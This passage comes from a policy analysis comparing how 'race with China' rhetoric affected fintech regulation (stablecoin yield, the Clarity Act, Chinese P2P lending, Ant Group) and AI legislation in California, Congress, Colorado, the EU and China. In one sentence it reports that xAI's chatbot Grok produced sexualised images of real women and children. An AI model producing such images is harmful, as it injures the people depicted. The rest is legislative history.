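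The law bars only issuers from paying interest. It does not clearly stop a trading platform such as Coinbase from using money shared by another company to pay "rewards" to customers who hold that company's token. The OCC first proposed presuming that such arrangements evaded the ban. Gayed's *The OCC Left One Door Open on Stablecoin Yield* (2026) explains that the final rule of 21 October 2026 dropped the presumption without declaring the rewards legal. The OCC can still challenge them, but it would have to prove its case. The American Bankers Association attacked the 721-page rule within hours, according to Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026).

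Crypto companies used a version of the race argument in this dispute. Just before China began letting banks pay interest on the digital yuan in January 2026, Coinbase's policy chief, Faryar Shirzad, warned that restricting rewards on American tokens would give foreign rivals an advantage. The OCC later decided in Coinbase's favor. But the company earns a great deal from these tokens and had defended rewards before China changed its policy, so it seems to have used the Chinese example to support a position it already held.

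### The market-structure bill

A second bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would set rules for trading most other crypto assets. It passed the House in July 2025. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), the Senate version ran to more than 600 pages and split oversight between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, with most of the power going to the CFTC. Critics saw this as a way to avoid scrutiny, because the CFTC is far smaller than the SEC. The industry replied that it had too little regulation and wanted more. Both could be right, since a law can add new rules but leave enforcement to an agency without enough staff.

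The dispute over interest continued as the bill moved through the Senate. A draft published in July 2026 contained wording on stablecoin interest that banks had already disavowed and an ethics agreement that fell short of what Democrats wanted (Williams, 2026, *Senate Republicans release latest crypto bill language*). At the end of that month, senators were still considering whether to offer the banks' preferred wording on the floor. The ethics question was whether officials, including Trump, whose family owns crypto businesses, could profit from the industry. *Crypto bill in limbo as stakeholders ramp up recess efforts* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who had supported the bill in committee, wanted stronger protections against self-dealing before he would vote for it again.

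On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on advancing the bill, which needed 60 votes. No Democrat supported it. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that three Republicans opposed it because they feared its effect on community bank lending, and that a fourth switched to no for procedural reasons. By then the industry had spent $206 million on the midterm elections, more than any other corporate interest.

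The bill lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A report by DefiLlama Research and the crypto exchange Bybit called passage before then possible but unlikely (Bulusu 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and Elizabeth Warren, a leading opponent of the bill, is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to the newsletter *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now*.

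Supporters of both the GENIUS Act and the later bill said that America had to lead the world in crypto, yet the GENIUS Act won 68 votes in the Senate, 18 of them from Democrats, and the later bill won 49. The argument had not changed much in fourteen months, but Trump's crypto interests had become a bigger issue, an election was close, and the banks were no longer satisfied with the wording on interest.

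Regulation of crypto trading has loosened anyway, through weaker enforcement. As NPR notes, the SEC policed the industry aggressively under Biden and changed course under Trump, who chose a former industry adviser to lead the agency. In early 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase. This change in enforcement required no vote in Congress, and a later administration can reverse it just as easily.

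### China's reversal

China's government promoted online finance before restricting it. In 2014 Premier Li Keqiang promised to support the industry's healthy development. Peer-to-peer lenders, websites that match savers with borrowers, grew to about 5,000 by the regulator's count, with almost no supervision. Some were frauds. Ezubao took more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people, mostly for projects that did not exist, before it collapsed in December 2015.

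In August 2016 Chinese regulators barred peer-to-peer lending platforms from pooling investors' money or guaranteeing returns, and limited how much each person could borrow. Many platforms could not make a profit under these rules, and hundreds failed in the summer of 2018. By mid-November 2020 none was still operating. Guo Shuqing, the head of the banking regulator, said that year that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan. New evidence about the hazard explains well why regulators tightened the rules. Limited regulatory capacity explains why they acted so late, because the central government had left much of the supervision to local officials who lacked the expertise.

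The case of Ant Group, which owns the payment service Alipay, is harder to interpret. In November 2020 Ant was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion, in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai that compared Chinese banks to pawnshops and called the international capital standards a club for old people. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules for online lending. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

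The draft rules addressed a real weakness. Ant arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. Banks and other investors funded the rest and would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. The draft would have required an online lender to provide at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. If that requirement had applied to all of Ant's lending, its share would have risen from about 43 billion yuan to about 645 billion.

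Regulators had been working on such rules before Ma spoke. New requirements for financial holding companies, which covered Ant, took effect on 1 November. But the timing of the suspension suggests that the speech mattered, since officials had approved the sale weeks earlier with full knowledge of how Ant lent. State-owned banks also stood to gain from limits on a competitor, and the Communist Party had its own reasons to restrain a powerful businessman. Officials probably chose the content of the rules out of concern about risk and their timing for political reasons.

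China took these steps while its rivalry with the United States was intensifying, and it restricted a company that led the world in mobile payments. Chinese leaders plainly wanted to be ahead in financial technology, but they did not conclude that the field's most successful company needed lighter rules.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Race rhetoric | Incumbents | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
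| Britain since 2023 | Strong, and reflected in the law | Banks and exchanges wanted lighter rules | Fairly high | Some rules looser or later, consumer protection largely intact |
| Wirecard | Little, though politicians valued a national champion | The company accused its critics of manipulation | Divided powers, little expertise in fraud | Weak enforcement until the collapse, then stricter rules |
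| Federal fintech charter | Little | State regulators opposed it | Legal authority in doubt | Never used |
| GENIUS Act | Strong | Crypto firms wanted a law, banks wanted a ban on interest | New powers for banking regulators | Mostly stricter, with exemptions |
| Clarity Act | Strong | Crypto firms in favour, banks opposed to its wording on interest | Main regulator far smaller than the SEC | Blocked in the Senate |
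| Peer-to-peer lenders and Ant | The state wanted to lead | State banks stood to gain from limits | Weak local supervision, then sweeping central powers | Much stricter |

The outcomes follow the balance between incumbents more closely than the rhetoric. Britain loosened rules where the financial industry was largely united. In the United States, where banks and crypto companies disagreed, the race argument did not settle the matter, and the text of each bill changed with the bargaining over interest. This fits Peltzman's account of competing groups better than an account of one industry and its regulator.

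Whether anyone noticed the danger in time depended most on regulatory capacity. BaFin, the FCA in the London Capital & Finance case and China's local governments all missed frauds or failures, although nobody had recently loosened the rules to beat a rival. The bank-examiner study also linked spending on training to stricter supervision. Relaxing a few rules and enforcing the rest may protect savers better than keeping every rule when regulators cannot read a company's accounts.

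## The record of AI legislation

Race rhetoric is very common in AI policy, but there have been few binding rules for it to weaken, because the United States has no general law on the safety of AI models. Most of the disputes since 2022 have been over bills, executive orders and laws that had not yet taken effect. The best evidence comes from a handful of cases in which officials had to vote on, sign or veto a measure.

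### The case that the rhetoric works

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, began following the race argument before ChatGPT existed. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces the argument through antitrust, privacy and industrial policy. In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that bills to limit the power of large platforms threatened national security. Twelve former defence officials made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. A vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could hold back American companies in a global race with China.

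Neither the platform bills nor the privacy bill became law, but the companies had also lobbied against them on other grounds. The institute itself reports that President Biden rejected the race argument in his 2021 order on competition, and that China was then getting tougher with its own technology giants. It thinks the argument has worked best at winning public money for AI and computer chips. Subsidies have fewer organised opponents than deregulation, so this success is weak evidence of the argument's effect on safety rules.

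Transformer, a publication on AI policy, names the people who spread the story of an AI race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. That August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI.

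Transformer also shows that opposing sides can use the race argument. The Biden administration used the race to justify restricting exports of advanced chips, and Anthropic wanted those controls tightened. The chipmaker Nvidia called them misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's version suited its business or its existing views, so it is hard to believe that the rhetoric alone determined the policy. Transformer is not neutral either. The article discloses that its main funder also financed some of the groups that shaped Biden's approach.

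Abiri's evidence that the race story narrows lawmakers' choices consists mostly of statements by officials and companies. Google, for example, asked the federal government in 2025 to override state laws on the most advanced models, and Altman told senators that he wanted regulation "that does not slow us down". These statements show that the argument was widespread, but not that anyone changed position because of it. Abiri also notes that Democrats accept the goal of beating China and argue that good safety rules would help achieve it.

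The clearest loosening of a federal AI rule came on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order requiring safety reports from AI companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Trump's adviser David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 cannot have prompted the decision, because Republicans had promised it in their platform six months earlier. They complained there that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and did not mention China in that passage.

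### The case that the race is real

Many people who use the argument believe it, and they have reasons. In *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, published by R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, McBride warns that China is bringing AI into every sector of its economy and could greatly extend its global influence. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, told StateScoop that America could not win while conflicting state laws restricted its companies.

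A lead in AI could also last. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, acknowledge that the makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines and stealth aircraft have kept their leads for decades, but they think AI knowledge spreads much faster. They also take seriously the possibility that an AI able to improve itself would widen a small lead, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that process.

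Abiri argues that a lead in AI is not durable, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The figure can support either side of the debate over safety rules. If leads vanish within months, they are not worth giving up safety rules for. But a company with a rival just behind also has the most to lose from a delay, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts.

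None of this is enough to justify light rules. McBride's proposals include faster adoption of AI within the United States and partnerships abroad, neither of which requires weaker safety rules. Castro objects to conflicting laws, but a strict national law would also remove the conflict. Anyone who wants to drop a particular rule would have to show that it slows companies enough to make them lose the lead, and that keeping the lead matters more than preventing the harm.

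### California's veto and the law that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. CalChamber, California's main business lobby, said the bill had put the state's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk, an argument that applies to competition from other states as well as from China.

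Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) names no rival country. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and warned against curtailing innovation. But he rejected the idea that a state should not regulate AI's risks to national security.

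Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models, so the size threshold had not been a decisive objection. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents such as the theft of a model. It has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause. An expert panel he convened after the veto had recommended more transparency. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while the Chamber of Commerce still opposed it.

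The lighter burden on companies probably explains Newsom's change of mind better than anything said about China. Industry-funded groups were still warning about China in 2025, and he signed the bill anyway. The panel's report may also have mattered, since he had asked for rules based on evidence.

SB 53 may do little to protect people. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies by publishing a brief, general description of its safety practices, and that the law offers no realistic way to demand more. Because the law is so easy to satisfy, it can hardly slow companies racing to develop AI.

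### The Senate's vote on a moratorium

Conditions strongly favored race rhetoric in the campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that Sacks and another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported it. A trade association called the ban important in the race against China, and advertisements repeated the message. The House had already passed it as part of Trump's budget bill.

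Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban to fit the Senate's budget rules, tying it to federal grants for internet access. Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans disliked the risk to those grants and thought their own states had good AI laws. One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had recently protected musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She agreed a weaker version with Cruz, abandoned it, and then proposed removing the ban, which the Senate did on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

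The vote count exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote was still a heavy defeat for the companies, and state laws stayed in force.

Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, backed Blackburn's amendment. Two months earlier, at Cruz's hearing on "Winning the AI Race", she had said "we want to win against China". She evidently did not think winning required giving up state laws. Many respondents to RAND's survey held the same combination of views.

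### The order against state laws

After failing in Congress, the administration tried to bypass it with an order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that the United States is "in a race with adversaries" and that its companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It argues that fifty sets of state rules are especially hard on start-ups, that some state laws force ideological bias into AI models, and that some regulate activity beyond state borders.

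The order gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on the states:

- A task force at the Justice Department would challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" laws, and states with such laws would lose access to some internet funding.
- Other agencies would consider making grants conditional on states not enforcing their AI laws.
- Two White House advisers would draft a national law to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and a few other subjects.

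The order did not cancel any state requirement. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws remain in effect unless someone successfully challenges them or Congress overrides them.

The order's choice of target casts doubt on its stated motive of beating China. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the order singled out only one state law, Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Laws on the most advanced models would have been more obvious targets, because those models compete with Chinese ones. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law in April 2026, it argued that the law itself compelled discrimination and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg summarises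 the complaint). The target and the argument fit a domestic dispute about diversity policy better than a technology race.

Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement of the original law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that the new law drops the duty on developers and users of AI to take care to avoid discrimination. It keeps requirements on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, which apply from January 2027.

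Colorado is the clearest case of a state cutting back an AI law it had already passed, but the federal campaign did not start the revision. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law in 2024, and he convened a group to revise it in the autumn of 2025, before Trump's order. The lawsuit and the approaching deadline probably sped up the final vote. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the revision to concerns about overregulation, and such concerns can spread without anyone mentioning China.

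### A new hazard and a federal bill

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, administration officials who had dismissed such risks then set up voluntary testing and considered requiring companies to get a licence before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public, although a successor is now generally available.

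The administration was still talking about a race, with Trump saying in September that whoever wins AI wins. New evidence about a hazard therefore moved policy towards control while the rhetoric stayed much the same. Rivalry may even have contributed to this shift, since a model that can break into computers is more alarming if an adversary might use it.

The same evidence helped produce a bipartisan bill. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that both presented the draft as a way for America to lead. The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three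 years, instead of the ten proposed in the moratorium.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft also offered federal safety requirements in return. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Licensed outside auditors would check companies' precautions, and a federal AI centre would receive $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules.

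Whether this would strengthen or weaken protection depends on how widely the courts read the override. If it covered only the laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois, Bullock thinks the exchange would be very reasonable. Federal regulators have far more expertise than the states. Illinois, for example, requires audits but lets companies choose and pay their auditors, and it has little power to stop them from picking the most lenient. But he expects courts to read the override more widely, and opposes the draft as written. He adds that a company might be able to hire an auditor and then ignore its advice.

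Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The draft has not changed any binding duty.

*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate by September, but Congress passed no major AI law before the November elections. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will produce a modest law. Overriding a veto takes two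 thirds of each chamber, so the race argument could still block a bill if it persuades only the president.

### Europe's postponement

The European Union has delayed binding AI rules that it had already passed. Its AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The amendment moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

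The official reason was that technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to define what that means in practice. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law. Those bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, so companies would have had to interpret the requirements themselves and might have got them wrong.

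Officials were also concerned about competitiveness. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay in a package meant to make Europe more competitive. The package also proposed lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies, a change unrelated to the missing standards.

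The design of the delay suggests that unfinished standards were at first the main reason for it. The Commission wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The Parliament and national governments preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around those, but the public will now wait until December 2027 for the duties to apply, even if the standards are finished early.

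The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, did not depend on the missing standards, because the Commission had published a code of practice for them in 2025. Its power to enforce these duties began on schedule in August 2026. If officials had mainly feared losing the AI race, they would have had the most reason to postpone these duties. However, most of the leading Western developers are American, so enforcing the rules costs European companies less. On balance, the missing standards explain why some delay was hard to avoid, and concern about competitiveness probably made governments more willing to accept a long one.

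The same amendment also tightened the law. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Early that year, xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real women and children. Few companies would want to argue publicly that Europe needs such products to compete.

### China's plans for an AI law

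China already requires security assessments for public chatbots, although American race rhetoric often assumes that it will not restrain its own companies. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Chinese leaders also talk of a contest, and Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient rules may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage.

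China's promise of an AI law may not lead to one soon. The Chinese government listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. A new law might also serve industry by making the rules clearer. Still, if China is writing rules too, it is hard to argue that the United States would be restraining itself alone by regulating AI.

American rhetoric may also affect the debate in China. Samm Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is one person's remark, but studies that look only at American bills would miss such an effect.

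### Scoring rules that were never in force

Whether a decision counts as loosening often depends on what one compares it with.

| Decision | Compared with the duties in force at the time | Compared with the main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | No change | Looser than the bill |
| SB 53 | Stricter | Looser than SB 1047 |
| Senate vote on the moratorium | No change | Stricter than the House version, which would have suspended state laws |
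| Colorado's replacement law | Stricter from 2027 | Looser than the 2024 law, which never took effect |
| House draft of June 2026 | No change so far | Unclear until the scope of the override is settled |
| EU amendment | Stricter, because of the new ban | High-risk duties start later than the 2024 law required |

Neither the duties in force nor the strictest proposal works as a baseline for judging every one of these decisions. Hardly any of them loosened existing duties, so race rhetoric looks harmless if those duties are the only baseline. Almost every compromise looks like a defeat for safety when compared with the strictest proposal.

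The more likely an alternative rule was to take effect, the more weight it should have as a baseline. SB 1047 needed only Newsom's signature, so it is reasonable to say that Californians lost a set of duties because of his veto. Colorado's original law had already been enacted, with a start date. A bill that never left committee is a much weaker baseline.

Researchers could compare successive versions of a bill and list the duties that disappeared, such as the liability for harm that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. They could then look for the arguments that legislators and lobbyists used against each duty. Like comparisons of agency rules, this method would miss proposals that nobody wrote down.
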